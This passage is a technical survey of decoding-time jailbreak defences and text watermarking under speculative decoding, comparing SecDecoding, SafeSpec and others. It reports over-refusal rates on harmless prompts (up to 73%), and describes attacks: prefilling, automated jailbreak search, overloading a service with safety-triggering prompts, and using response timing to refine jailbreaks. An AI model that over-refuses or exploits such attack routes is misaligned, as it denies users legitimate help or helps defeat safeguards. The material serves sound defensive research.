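On Qwen2-7B, the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 68% to 1%. The test was lenient because it limited answers to 32 tokens and counted any answer that contained a typical refusal phrase as safe, so it could not detect a model that refuses first and complies later.

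Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding slowed the 72-billion-parameter model from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second and the 70-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 2.3. The two small Qwen models together have only about 4% as many parameters as the large one, so model size doesn't explain such large losses. In the Llama test, guidance added 296 ms per token, more than twice the 139 ms that the 70-billion-parameter model took by itself. Most of the added time is probably software overhead. Wang and colleagues used Hugging Face Transformers, and an optimised inference engine should run the small models much faster.

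### Rejected drafts and extra passes

Guidance can greatly reduce the acceptance rate. Suppose a jailbreak leads the main model to start its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.80, "Sorry" with 0.12 and anything else with 0.08. An ordinary draft model predicts 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so the two distributions overlap by 0.95 and the engine keeps 95% of its drafts at this position. If guidance changes the main model's probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the overlap falls to 0.20 and the engine keeps only 20% of its drafts.

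The output still follows the guided distribution exactly, but the engine gets fewer tokens from each pass of the large model.

The table shows the effect if guidance lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.5 in an engine that drafts four tokens at a time. Each draft pass takes 5% as long as a target pass. A round consists of four draft passes, one target pass and any passes by guiding models.

| Decoding method | Acceptance rate | Tokens per round | Time per round, in target passes | Speed relative to plain decoding |
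|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | – | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Speculative decoding without guidance | 0.8 | 3.36 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| With guidance, ignoring the guiding models' own time | 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| With two small guiding models | 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| With one guiding model as large as the target | 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The lower acceptance rate alone cuts generation speed by 42%. The guiding models add further delay because the engine must compute guided probabilities at every drafted position. Each guiding model can score all four drafted tokens in a single pass, but a full-size expert's pass takes as long as the target model's. Generation is then slower than it would be without speculative decoding.

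If the expert is a LoRA adapter, the engine could run it in the same batch as the original model and read the shared weights only once. This would save most of the time the extra pass takes, as long as the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. The request would still need two KV caches.

The slowdown depends on how many tokens the method guides. In principle, SafeDecoding could keep almost the full speed-up. The engine would generate the two guided tokens with both models and without drafts, which takes the time of four target passes, and use ordinary speculative decoding for the rest. A 500-token answer would then be generated 2.75 times as fast as with plain decoding, compared with 2.80 times without SafeDecoding. A full-size expert that guided the whole answer would reduce the speed to about 0.9 times that of plain decoding.

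### Support in vLLM

The usual way to add guidance to vLLM is a custom logits processor, which is code that adjusts the model's scores before the engine picks a token. In version 0.14.0, combining any custom processor with speculative decoding caused an error. The current documentation explains how the rows of scores correspond to requests when speculative decoding is on, so the general ban seems to be gone. Support now depends on the processor, and one of vLLM's current examples, which penalises repeated phrases, still does not start with speculative decoding on.

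Rejected drafts cause the same problem here as they do for probes that keep running values. A repetition penalty, for example, has to count the first two drafted tokens when it adjusts the scores for the third, then remove them from the count if the engine rejects them. SecDecoding would need similar handling because the strength of its adjustment depends on the position in the answer and the text so far.

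The processor receives only the main model's scores, so the developer also has to run the guiding models and manage their KV caches. According to a thread on vLLM's forum, *Standalone draft model is removed in v0.x releases (x>10)*, vLLM dropped separate draft models in version 0.10.0 partly because managing caches for several models was difficult. The feature has since returned, and Kadadekar (2026) used a separate draft model with version 0.19 in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*.

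### A safe model as the drafter

SecDecoding can recover much of the lost speed by drafting with its safe small model. In the earlier example, this model might assign a probability of 0.10 to "Sure", 0.85 to "Sorry" and 0.05 to anything else. Its overlap with the guided distribution would be 0.95 instead of 0.20. Drafting adds little work because the method has to run this model anyway. The ordinary small model and the main model then score the drafts in parallel.

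With this change, Wang and colleagues raised the speed of the guided 72-billion-parameter model from 2.5 to 5.6 tokens per second, 1.51 times the speed of the undefended model. The guided 70-billion-parameter model went from 2.3 to 7.2, the same speed as without a defence. These speeds are averages over jailbreak prompts, so they don't show how fast the models would serve ordinary users. The comparison also leaves out speculative decoding without guidance, so we can't tell how much guidance reduced the possible speed-up.

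Wang and colleagues describe the combination as lossless in theory, but their printed algorithm returns only the accepted drafts. It omits the replacement token that exact speculative decoding draws after a rejection. An implementation would need that step to preserve the guided distribution.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, go further and use a single small model as both drafter and guide. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to return to a refusal even if an answer has already begun harmfully. It then works with a larger model as follows:

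1. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model scores them in one pass.
2. The engine mixes the two models' probabilities. In its utility mode, the small model has a weight of 0.3, and the engine normally considers only tokens that both models rank highly. In its safety mode, the small model has a weight of 0.8, and a high rank in either model is enough.
3. The engine chooses tokens from the mixture and keeps the drafts up to the first one that differs from its choice.
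4. After every seven tokens, it calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that came from accepted drafts. A low ratio switches it to the safety mode and a high ratio to the utility mode.

The threshold starts at 0.6, so four or fewer matches out of seven trigger the safety mode. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the two modes.) The rule works because both models tend to answer harmless requests, while on a jailbreak the large model often complies and the small one refuses. The method therefore uses a low acceptance rate, which only slows other methods down, to detect possible jailbreaks.

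Mixing in the drafter's own probabilities also makes its drafts easier to accept. If the two models overlap by a and the small model has weight w, the mixture overlaps with the small model by

w + (1 − w)a.

For an original overlap of 0.6, the formula gives 0.72 in the utility mode and 0.92 in the safety mode. It assumes random sampling, whereas the tests used greedy decoding, and it ignores the restriction to highly ranked tokens. But it shows that guidance can speed up speculative decoding when it moves the target towards the draft model.

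However, a much weaker model now influences every answer, which can make answers worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama2-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Llama3.1-8B, which was guided by a newer small model, dropped from 81.8% to 75.2%. Ratings of general chat answers changed less.

On a mix of 50 harmful and harmless prompts, the defended models generated tokens faster than plain decoding without the defense: 1.09 times as fast for Vicuna-7B, 1.12 for Llama2-7B and 1.41 for Llama2-13B. The larger model gains more because TinyLlama is smaller relative to it. The algorithm yields at most three tokens per pass of the large model, so even with perfect drafts Llama2-13B would run only about 2.4 times as fast as plain decoding, if the time for a pass were proportional to model size. Wang and colleagues didn't test ordinary speculative decoding either.

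The method is much better than SafeDecoding against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. When the attacker supplied 20 harmful tokens, attacks on Llama2-13B succeeded in 32% of cases without a defence, 31% with SafeDecoding and 5% with the new method. SafeDecoding depends on controlling the opening words, which the attacker has already chosen in these attacks. SafeDecoding did better on Vicuna against PAIR, an automated search for jailbreaks, which succeeded in 4% of cases with SafeDecoding and 18% with the new method.

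The switching rule becomes less sensitive as the answer grows. The threshold drops by 0.1 after every check that leaves the mode unchanged, so it reaches zero after 42 tokens in the same mode. From then on, the engine switches to the safety mode only if it rejects every draft in a group of seven tokens. An answer that becomes harmful after a harmless start may therefore not trigger the switch, although the small model keeps its weight of 0.3.

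### SafeSpec's check of whole reasoning steps

The methods above alter the probabilities of individual tokens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, instead check longer segments and rewrite only those that look unsafe. Their main test used Qwen3-32B as the target and Qwen3-1.7B as the draft model:

1. The draft model writes a segment, typically one step of reasoning.
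2. The target model reads the segment, followed by a short instruction to rate its correctness from 0 to 9. In the same pass, a small classifier called the safety head estimates the probability that the text is safe.
3. If the safety score is at least 0.4 and the quality score is 9, the engine keeps the segment. If the segment is safe but has a lower quality score, the target model writes its own version.
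4. If the safety score is below 0.4, the engine removes the segment and inserts a reflection prompt. This tells the model to check whether the text is potentially harmful and, if so, to refuse.
5. The draft model then writes 20 candidates for the next segment. The target model scores them, and the engine keeps the one with the highest safety score. A limit on retries prevents endless loops.

The safety head is a probe on the target model's last layer. It uses the activation of the segment's final token, which comes just before the rating instruction, so the instruction can't influence the result. The head has about 13 million parameters, 0.04% of the target's 32 billion. Xu and colleagues trained it on partial answers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had labelled safe or unsafe.

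Returning to the earlier text (rollback) matters because a harmful segment makes further harmful text more likely. The reflection prompt then raises the chance p that a new candidate is safe, and the number of candidates K raises the chance that at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If only one candidate in ten were safe, 20 independent candidates would include a safe one 88% of the time.

The next table gives the main results for Qwen3-32B. Speed is measured on mathematics and science questions, relative to plain decoding. Attack success is averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark that the model refused. SafeSpec builds on SpecReason, an earlier acceleration method without a safety check.

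| Method | Speed | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 1.00 | 65% | 1% |
| Speculative decoding | 1.38 | 65% | 1% |
| SpecReason | 2.14 | 67% | 8% |
| SafeDecoding | 0.82 | 32% | 20% |
| SecDecoding | 0.61 | 22% | 42% |
| SafeSpec | 2.06 | 7% | 10% |

The 15% reduction in attack success reported in the paper's abstract is the difference of 15 percentage points between SafeSpec and SecDecoding. Compared with the undefended model, the reduction is 58 points.

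SafeSpec also reached 7% attack success on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 12% over-refusal and a speed of 1.76. SafeDecoding came close, with 9% attack success and 16% over-refusal, but its speed was only 0.78. SecDecoding gave no protection on this model, with 53% attack success compared with 51% without a defence. In its own paper, SecDecoding reduced attack success on a Llama model of the same size from 90% to 12%. The SafeSpec paper doesn't state the settings it used for SecDecoding, and poor settings could explain the difference.

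Xu and colleagues also tested SafeSpec with parts removed. Without the reflection prompt, which tells the model to reconsider, attack success on Qwen3-32B rose from 7% to 44%. With one candidate instead of 20, it rose from 7% to 22%. (The paper reports 27%, but its seven individual results average 22%.) Most of the protection therefore comes from the reflection prompt, though the extra candidates also help.

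Refusing as soon as the safety head raises an alarm reduced attack success to 1% but raised over-refusal to 73%. The head evidently raises many false alarms, which rewriting can correct. However, SafeSpec entered its safety mode only 0.32 times per prompt on average on XSTest. If 73% of those prompts had set off the alarm, the average should have been at least about 0.7. The two tests may have used different prompts or settings.

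A simpler alternative did well in the same paper. When the smallest Qwen3Guard model checked each finished answer and replaced unsafe ones with a fixed refusal, attack success fell to 2% and over-refusal was 22%. Such a guard doesn't change the main model's probabilities, so it works with any form of speculative decoding. But users have to wait for the complete answer, and the paper reports no speed for this method.

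### How to read the 2.06

SafeSpec owes its high speed to SpecReason, which accepts a whole step from the draft model if the target model gives it a high enough quality score. The target might never have written that step itself, so the output no longer follows the target's distribution, as it would under exact speculative decoding. The 2.06x speedup is therefore not evidence that exact speculative decoding can be made safe at twice the speed of plain decoding.

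The generated text may also retain some of the draft model's weaknesses. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 58% with plain decoding, 53% with SpecReason and 52% with SafeSpec. SafeSpec lowered accuracy by only one to two points on two sets of mathematics problems.

Exact speculative decoding guarantees that an unsafe draft model can't make the answers less safe, though it can slow the system down. SpecReason lacks this guarantee. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and used it with an unchanged target model at temperature zero, where the engine always takes the most likely token. All 4,006 outputs were identical to those with an ordinary draft model. In SafeSpec, by contrast, text from the draft model can reach the user if the target model and the safety head both rate it well.

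The comparison with SpecReason best shows how much SafeSpec's safety check slows decoding. Speed fell 4%, from 2.14 to 2.06, and on the DeepSeek model it fell 3%, from 1.81 to 1.76. The loss is small because harmless prompts triggered the safety mode only 0.04 times on average. The safety head would also work with exact speculative decoding, as other probes do. If the loss there were also 4%, the speed on Qwen3-32B would be about 1.3.

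Ordinary speculative decoding was only 1.38 times as fast as the target model alone, well below the 2.8 times in the worked example. This is partly because the draft model was relatively slow. Run by itself, it was 6.42 times as fast as the target. If its answers were about as long as the target's, each draft pass took about 16% as long as a target pass, compared with 5% in the example. At that ratio, even an acceptance rate of 0.8 with four drafted tokens would give a speedup of only about 2.1 times.

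SafeDecoding's speed of 0.82 is harder to explain, because guiding two tokens should hardly slow the long answers that a reasoning model writes. But Xu and colleagues measured total inference time, which also depends on answer length. In the same comparison, two defences that only add text to the prompt had speeds of 1.07 and 1.16, even though extra prompt text can't make each token faster. Shorter answers probably account for much of that gain, and longer answers may account for part of SafeDecoding's slowdown. SafeDecoding would also be slower if it guided more than two tokens or was implemented inefficiently.

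The 0.61 for SecDecoding is close to the 0.68 its developers measured on Qwen2-72B without speculative decoding. They measured 1.51 on the same model when they used the safe small model as drafter. The SafeSpec comparison therefore seems to omit SecDecoding's faster version and so overstate the gap between the two methods.

### Speed under attack

On jailbreak prompts, SafeSpec's speed fell from 2.06 to 0.87 times that of plain decoding. These prompts triggered the safety mode 3.81 times on average. On XSTest's prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, SafeSpec ran at 1.83 times the speed of plain decoding.

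Xu and colleagues argue that the slowdown shows the defence is working, and compare it to a firewall that can't maintain full network speed during an attack. They also expect attacks to be a small part of traffic. If all requests would take equally long with plain decoding, the average speed is 2.03 times that of plain decoding when attacks make up 1% of requests, 1.81 times at 10%, and 1.22 times at 50%.

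This argument is convincing for normal traffic, but someone who wants to overload the service can send only prompts that trigger the safety mode. Each such request takes about 2.4 times as long as a harmless one. Asking for an answer ten times as long would add more load, but services usually limit the length of answers or charge for it. The discarded candidates never appear in the answer, so an operator who counts only delivered tokens would miss the work of generating them.

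Scoring the discarded candidates can also slow down other users. If each of the 20 candidates has 50 tokens, the target model has to process 1,000 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this takes an H100 about 65 ms of arithmetic, enough time for three decode steps for everyone in the batch. The 0.87 figure measures only the speed of attacked requests, so it doesn't include these delays to others. The delays would be more noticeable on a busy server, where speculative decoding has less spare capacity to use.

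The average of 3.81 triggers comes from prompts that attackers designed to obtain harmful answers. Prompts designed to waste time could cause more. SafeSpec limits the retries for each step, but the paper describes no limit for the whole answer, so a long answer that stays close to the safety threshold could trigger the safety mode many times. The operator could count discarded candidates towards each user's quota and end an answer after a few triggers. Harmless prompts would rarely reach such a limit.

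The other methods give attackers less of a slow path to exploit. SecDecoding with its safe drafter ran at 1.0 to 1.5 times the undefended speed on jailbreak prompts. In Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the safety mode gives the drafter more weight, which should raise the acceptance rate again.

A visible slowdown may also help attackers improve their prompts. Kadadekar cites earlier work in which observers used the timing of speculative decoding to identify users' inputs. A pause could similarly reveal that the safety head has raised an alarm, even if the final answer contains no refusal. An attacker could then keep changing a prompt until the pauses disappear. Sending tokens to the user at a constant rate would hide the pauses, but the service would have to delay finished text.

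## Watermarking text while using speculative decoding

A text watermark usually changes the source of randomness when the engine draws a token and leaves the token probabilities alone, whereas safety-guided decoding changes those probabilities. A secret key determines the random numbers, and anyone with the key can later test whether a text fits them and so probably came from the model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason for watermarking future Claude models. Google and OpenAI also watermark text, according to Meta's paper *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026).

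One of the simplest schemes, the Gumbel-max watermark, works like a race. For each candidate token v, the engine computes a number R(v) between 0 and 1 from the key, the last few tokens of the text and v itself. It then picks the token with the smallest value of

E(v) ÷ p(v), where E(v) = −ln R(v).

The sampler chooses the token v with the smallest E(v)/p(v). Over many keys, it chooses each token with exactly its usual probability p(v), so researchers call the watermark unbiased. The detector doesn't need the model. It recomputes R for every token in a text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − R), which average 1 per token in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

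Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, found that the race itself raised the time per token of Google's Gemma 7B by only 0.26%. The larger slowdown comes from combining watermarking with speculative decoding.

### One key and two models

Once the key is fixed, the race leaves the target model only one possible token, which an ordinary draft model matches only by chance. In the three-token example from the first section, the draft model's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target's were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the engine kept 80% of drafts. If only the target is watermarked, the engine keeps 39% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1).

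Giving the draft model the same key recovers most of the loss. Both models then use the same track lengths and differ only in their speeds. They pick the same token for 77.6% of keys, slightly less than the original 80%. The next table shows a key for which they pick different tokens.

| Token | Track length | Draft speed | Draft time | Target speed | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
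| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 2.25 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.3 | 3.33 |

For 2.4% of keys in the keyed race, the draft model picks B and the target model picks A, so the engine has to reject B. Ordinary speculative decoding never replaces B with A, because the draft model already proposes A more often than the target model would pick it. These replacements account for the whole gap between the two methods. With five drafted tokens, the yield falls from 3.69 to 3.49 tokens per pass, a loss of 5%.

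The loss arises because the target model picks its token without using the draft model's choice. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) studies this problem for two parties who share random numbers but can't communicate, and finds that a small amount of communication restores agreement almost to the full overlap.

The two rates are equal when there are only two possible tokens. Suppose the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The winner depends only on the ratio of the two track lengths, and the models disagree for exactly 20% of keys, which is also the rejection rate without a watermark.

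### The theorem of Hu and Huang

Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that a gap of this kind is unavoidable for larger vocabularies. They set two conditions:

- **Strength:** for every key, speculative decoding produces exactly the same distribution of tokens as the watermark would without it.
- **Efficiency:** averaged over keys, the acceptance rate equals Σ min(p(x), q(x)), the rate without a watermark.

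The theorem states that no unbiased watermark can meet both conditions for every pair of draft and target distributions if the vocabulary has more than two tokens. The only exception is a trivial watermark that changes nothing. The proof assumes that both models use the same keyed random numbers, though each may apply them in its own way, and it allows any rule for accepting and replacing a draft token. It has four steps:

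1. Suppose the draft and target distributions are identical. Efficiency then requires the engine to accept every draft, so the output is simply the watermarked draft. Strength requires this to match the watermarked target, so the watermark must treat both models alike.
2. For a given key, the acceptance rate can't exceed the overlap of the two watermarked distributions. On average, watermarking can only preserve or reduce this overlap. It preserves it only if a token that the target rates at least as highly as the draft model does keeps that status under essentially every key, and likewise in reverse. The key in the table breaks this rule, since the draft model rates A higher before watermarking and the target does afterwards.
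3. If two distributions give a token the same probability, they must therefore still agree on it after watermarking. Its new probability can depend only on its old one, through some function F.
4. The new probabilities must add up to 1. With three tokens, this forces F to be the same for all of them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then give F(0.5) = 0.5, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give F(0.25) = 0.25. Repeated halving, together with the fact that F never decreases, gives F(p) = p everywhere, so the watermark changes nothing.

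The last step fails with two tokens because the new probabilities only need to satisfy F₁(p) + F₂(1 − p) = 1. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold set by the key satisfies this, and the two-token race uses such a function.

The theorem proves that a loss is unavoidable for some pair of distributions, but it doesn't give the size of that loss. Its strength condition is also strict. Hu and Huang point out that a particular detection score could stay the same or rise even when the distribution for a given key changes.

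### Keeping either strength or speed

Hu and Huang offer one scheme for each condition. To keep the watermark's strength, the engine watermarks both models with the same key and applies the usual acceptance rule to the watermarked probabilities. To keep the efficiency, it draws drafts from the watermarked draft model but accepts or rejects them using the original probabilities. Averaged over keys, the watermarked drafts follow the draft model's original distribution q, so the acceptance rate stays the same as without a watermark, but the tokens that replace rejected drafts carry no watermark.

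They tested both schemes on news summaries, with Llama-7B as the target model and a 68-million-parameter draft model that proposed four tokens at a time. Evidence in the table is the average negative logarithm of the p-value per token. The p-value is an upper bound on the chance that unmarked text would score as high.

| Method | Tokens per target pass | Time per token | Evidence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
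| Watermark only | 1.00 | 30.4 ms | 0.376 |
| Speculative decoding only | 2.13 | 19.3 ms | 0 |
| Both, keeping strength | 1.99 | 22.2 ms | 0.375 |
| Both, keeping efficiency | 2.13 | 20.8 ms | 0.083 |

Keeping the watermark's strength reduced the yield by 7% and raised the time per token by 15%. About half of the extra time probably came from computing the watermark, because the other scheme left the yield unchanged and still took 8% longer per token.

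Keeping speculative decoding efficient removed 78% of the watermark evidence, so a detector would need about four and a half times as much text. Nearly half of all tokens in this test were the last in their pass, and most of those were unmarked replacements. Rejections probably also cluster where the next word is hard to predict. Watermarking has the most tokens to choose from at those points, so leaving the replacements unmarked removes some of the best evidence.

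The strength-preserving scheme therefore looks like the better trade-off, and Hu and Huang call it highly practical. They also warn that its slightly lower speed could reveal to users that a service watermarks its text.

Both schemes have to record the contexts they have already used. If the same few tokens occur twice in a text, the key would give the same random numbers again and could bias the answer, so the engine skips the watermark the second time. The record has to include the position of a rejected draft, because the replacement token is not independent of that draft.

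### SynthID-Text in Gemini

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text (Dathathri et al., 2024) replaces the race with a tournament. In its basic form, the engine draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's distribution, and the key assigns each token a 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, the engine pairs the candidates, advances the one with the higher number from each pair, and breaks ties at random. The winner after m rounds becomes the next token. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, and a faster equivalent calculation is available. The time per token on Gemma 7B rose by 0.57%.

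With two candidates per match, the watermark is unbiased. Before adopting this version, Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference. Using more than two candidates makes the watermark easier to detect, but it distorts the model's probabilities and can lower text quality.

Dathathri and colleagues combine the tournament with speculative decoding in two ways. The high-detectability configuration preserves the watermark but may accept fewer drafted tokens. The fast configuration may weaken detection, and it is guaranteed to preserve the acceptance rate only when the tournament is unbiased. In a test with Gemma 7B as the target, Gemma 2B as the draft model and three drafted tokens, the fast configuration's acceptance rate was very similar with and without the watermark.

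The fast configuration resembles Hu and Huang's efficient scheme, but uses a second key to mark the replacement tokens. The detector can't determine which key produced a token. Averaging the scores for both keys adds noise from the wrong one, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a scoring function to recover some of the lost signal.

### Later answers to the trade-off

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, replace the all-or-nothing strength condition with a measure of how much the key reveals about each token:

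strength = entropy of p − average entropy once the key is known.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and watermark strength is highest when the key removes all of that uncertainty. The fast configuration falls short because the engine still uses a random number to decide whether to accept a draft. He et al. derive that number from the key too, and prove that the method then reaches the maximum strength and the full acceptance rate while remaining unbiased.

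This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method fails Hu and Huang's first condition. For a given key, its output no longer follows the distribution that the original watermark would produce.

Maximum strength also assumes an ideal detector with access to the model's probabilities for every token. A practical detector has only the text and the key, and must infer which tokens were accepted drafts. The keyed acceptance number helps, since a low value makes acceptance more likely. In tests with Llama and Gemma models, He and colleagues kept the usual number of tokens per pass and detected more texts than with the earlier method. At 200 tokens, detection was close to that of a detector given the correct source of each token, draft or otherwise.

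In *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) keep the watermark at full strength and raise efficiency by drafting several alternatives for each position, so that the target model's keyed choice is more likely to be among them. They state that the theorem still holds for any fixed number of drafts. The gain depends on the target model checking the extra drafts, so it shrinks on a busy server.

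### Meta's second race

Sander and colleagues found a way to mark replacement tokens with the same keys as the draft tokens. In the example above, B wins the draft model's race at time 1.50. By then A has covered 0.90 of its track and has 0.10 left, while C has covered 0.15 and has 0.85 left. These random lengths are memoryless, so the remaining distances behave like fresh random numbers, although anyone with the key can still link them to it.

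A second race, between C and the tokens that could follow B, then decides whether to keep B. C runs at a speed of 1/3 because the acceptance rule would reject B one time in three and replace it with C. The tokens that could follow B share the remaining 2/3. If C finishes first, the engine replaces B with C. Otherwise, it keeps B and adds the winner as the next token. The engine never replaces B with A, so the extra 2.4% of rejections disappears.

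With longer drafts, the second race reproduces block verification, a form of speculative decoding that checks all drafted tokens together and runs 5% to 8% faster than checking them one by one. The theorem still holds because the output for a given key now depends on both the draft model and the target model.

Sander and colleagues compared several watermarks on Qwen3.5-9B, with a 0.8-billion-parameter draft model proposing eight tokens at a time. The table shows the share of 200-token answers detected when one unmarked text in 1,000 is wrongly flagged. TextSeal is Meta's earlier watermark and textGrain is OpenAI's.

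| Watermark | Detected without speculative decoding | Detected with it | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | Unchanged |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | Unchanged |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% | 67% | Unchanged |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own method | 89% | 84% | 5% fewer |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | Unchanged |

OpenAI's method applies the acceptance rule to watermarked probabilities, as Hu and Huang's first scheme does, and has a similar drawback. Its advantage over the second-key version comes from the last tokens of each pass, which made up 37% of the text in this test. In TextSeal2, these tokens scored 1.34 on average, close to the 1.42 average for accepted draft tokens.

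The test held the diversity of answers equal across methods, so the percentages are not each method's best detection rate. A plain Gumbel-max watermark gives the same answer whenever a user repeats a prompt. Newer schemes avoid this by leaving some randomness outside the key, which weakens the signal. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes how textGrain sets an explicit budget for this compromise.

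OpenAI's code for textGrain is not public, so Meta's team wrote its own version. In that version, the calculation took 1 to 3 ms per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 ms in a minimal form. It can't start until the model has produced its probabilities, so even the minimal form would add 4% to 8% to the 4.8 ms decode step from the first section. TextSeal2 doesn't need this calculation, but the team ran speculative decoding without batching and did not measure its wall-clock speed.

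### Why the theorem does not cover guided decoding

Hu and Huang's theorem applies to any unbiased sampling method with a shared key, whatever its purpose. For example, the same limit would hold if a company gave each customer a separate key to trace leaked text. The theorem does not cover biased watermarks, such as those that favour a keyed list of words, and He and colleagues leave open whether their own method can be extended to these.

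The theorem also doesn't cover safety-guided decoding, which deliberately changes the model's average behaviour. Guidance can lower the acceptance rate for the same basic reason as watermarking only the target model, which cut the rate from 80% to 39%. But no result shows that full-strength guidance must lower the rate. Drafting with the safe small model, as SecDecoding does, can restore the acceptance rate without weakening the guidance.

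## Resampling, rollback and choosing among several answers

Resampling discards all or part of an answer and generates it again. Unlike guidance or watermarking, it doesn't change how the engine draws a token, so continuous batching, CUDA graphs and speculative decoding keep working. But the server uses compute and memory on text that no user will read, and it often can't stream the answer.

A service can regenerate an answer that fails a check, roll back to a point before the fault, or generate N answers and keep the one a scoring model rates safest (best-of-N). The table uses the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens in 10 seconds.

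| Procedure | What the engine discards | KV cache that survives | When the user sees the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate after a failed check | The whole answer | The prompt's | After 10 seconds, or 20 if the first answer fails |
| Roll back | The text from the fault onwards | The prompt's and that of the text before the fault | After 0.64 seconds, if a guard checks chunks of 32 tokens |
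| Best-of-N | N − 1 complete answers | The prompt's, which all candidates share | When the longest candidate is finished and scored |

### Regenerating a flagged answer

A second attempt can reuse the prompt's keys and values from the prefix cache, so the engine repeats only the decode. Suppose every answer takes 10 seconds, and a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, which the service regenerates once. The server's mean work rises by 2% and the mean wait rises to 10.2 seconds, but 2% of users wait 20 seconds, so the 99th-percentile delay doubles.

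The doubling depends on answers having equal lengths. In real traffic, the slowest 1% of requests are mostly long answers, whether or not the guard flags them. If lengths followed an exponential distribution, the 99th percentile would rise by only 2% if the new answer's length were unrelated to the old one's, or 4% if the two lengths were the same. The affected users would still wait about twice as long, so an operator has to compare flagged requests with similar unflagged ones to see the delay.

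Retries can also weaken the check. Suppose a jailbreak makes every attempt harmful and the guard misses 2% of harmful answers, independently each time. A harmful answer then gets through on 2% of these requests if the service refuses after the first flag, but on 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% if it allows up to five attempts. Rewriting the flagged text instead of regenerating it carries a similar risk if the guard checks each new version.

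In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of resampling on a version of Llama-3-8B they had fine-tuned. With random sampling, 14.4% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Picking the safer of two answers lowered that rate, but a model trained to discard its own unsafe text had an even lower rate, 2.8%, with a single answer. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, graded the answers, so these rates leave out any harmful answers it missed.

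### Rolling back part of an answer

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful to start over because of a single toxic phrase in pages of text. If a 500-token answer goes wrong at token 380 and a guard notices at token 400, starting over adds 400 tokens of work, or 80% of the answer's length, while rolling back 20 tokens adds 4%.

Rollback takes almost no time because the engine just drops the cache entries of the discarded tokens and continues from the last token it keeps. But greedy decoding would then produce the same text again unless something else changes. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026), a general error-correction method, restores the cache to its state one token earlier and then alters the activation at one layer. SafeSpec, from the section on guided decoding, inserts a reflection prompt.

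A service can roll back only text that the user hasn't seen, so it has to check each piece before showing it. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total delay, using answers that average 160 tokens in 16 sentences and a guard that takes 36 ms per check. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 3.2 seconds to write such an answer. If the model pauses for every check, the total is 3.8 seconds. If the guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next, the total is 3.24 seconds, the same as with one check at the end. But the first sentence can appear after about 0.24 seconds instead of 3.24.

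Tool actions are harder to undo than generated text. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the response can't prevent actions the system has already executed, and neither can a rollback.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model itself to generate a special reset token when its answer becomes unsafe and then start again. The service removes everything up to that token from the final answer, but the discarded text stays in the model's context and in the KV cache, so the engine handles it all as one ordinary request with a longer answer.

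The delay measurements used vLLM on one H100. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B reset about half of its answers, and 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. The first token that the user keeps arrived one second later on average, or about two seconds later for an answer with a reset. The throughput of useful tokens fell by about 12%. On ordinary prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset, resets were rare and throughput hardly changed.

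Some resets were unnecessary. In one example, the model discarded a refusal and wrote another. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the slowdown while keeping a similar level of safety.

The one-second figure is too low for a service that never retracts text it has shown. If an answer contains no reset, its first token is also the first one the user keeps, but a reset remains possible until the answer is complete. The service has to hold back the text until then or risk removing some of it from the screen.

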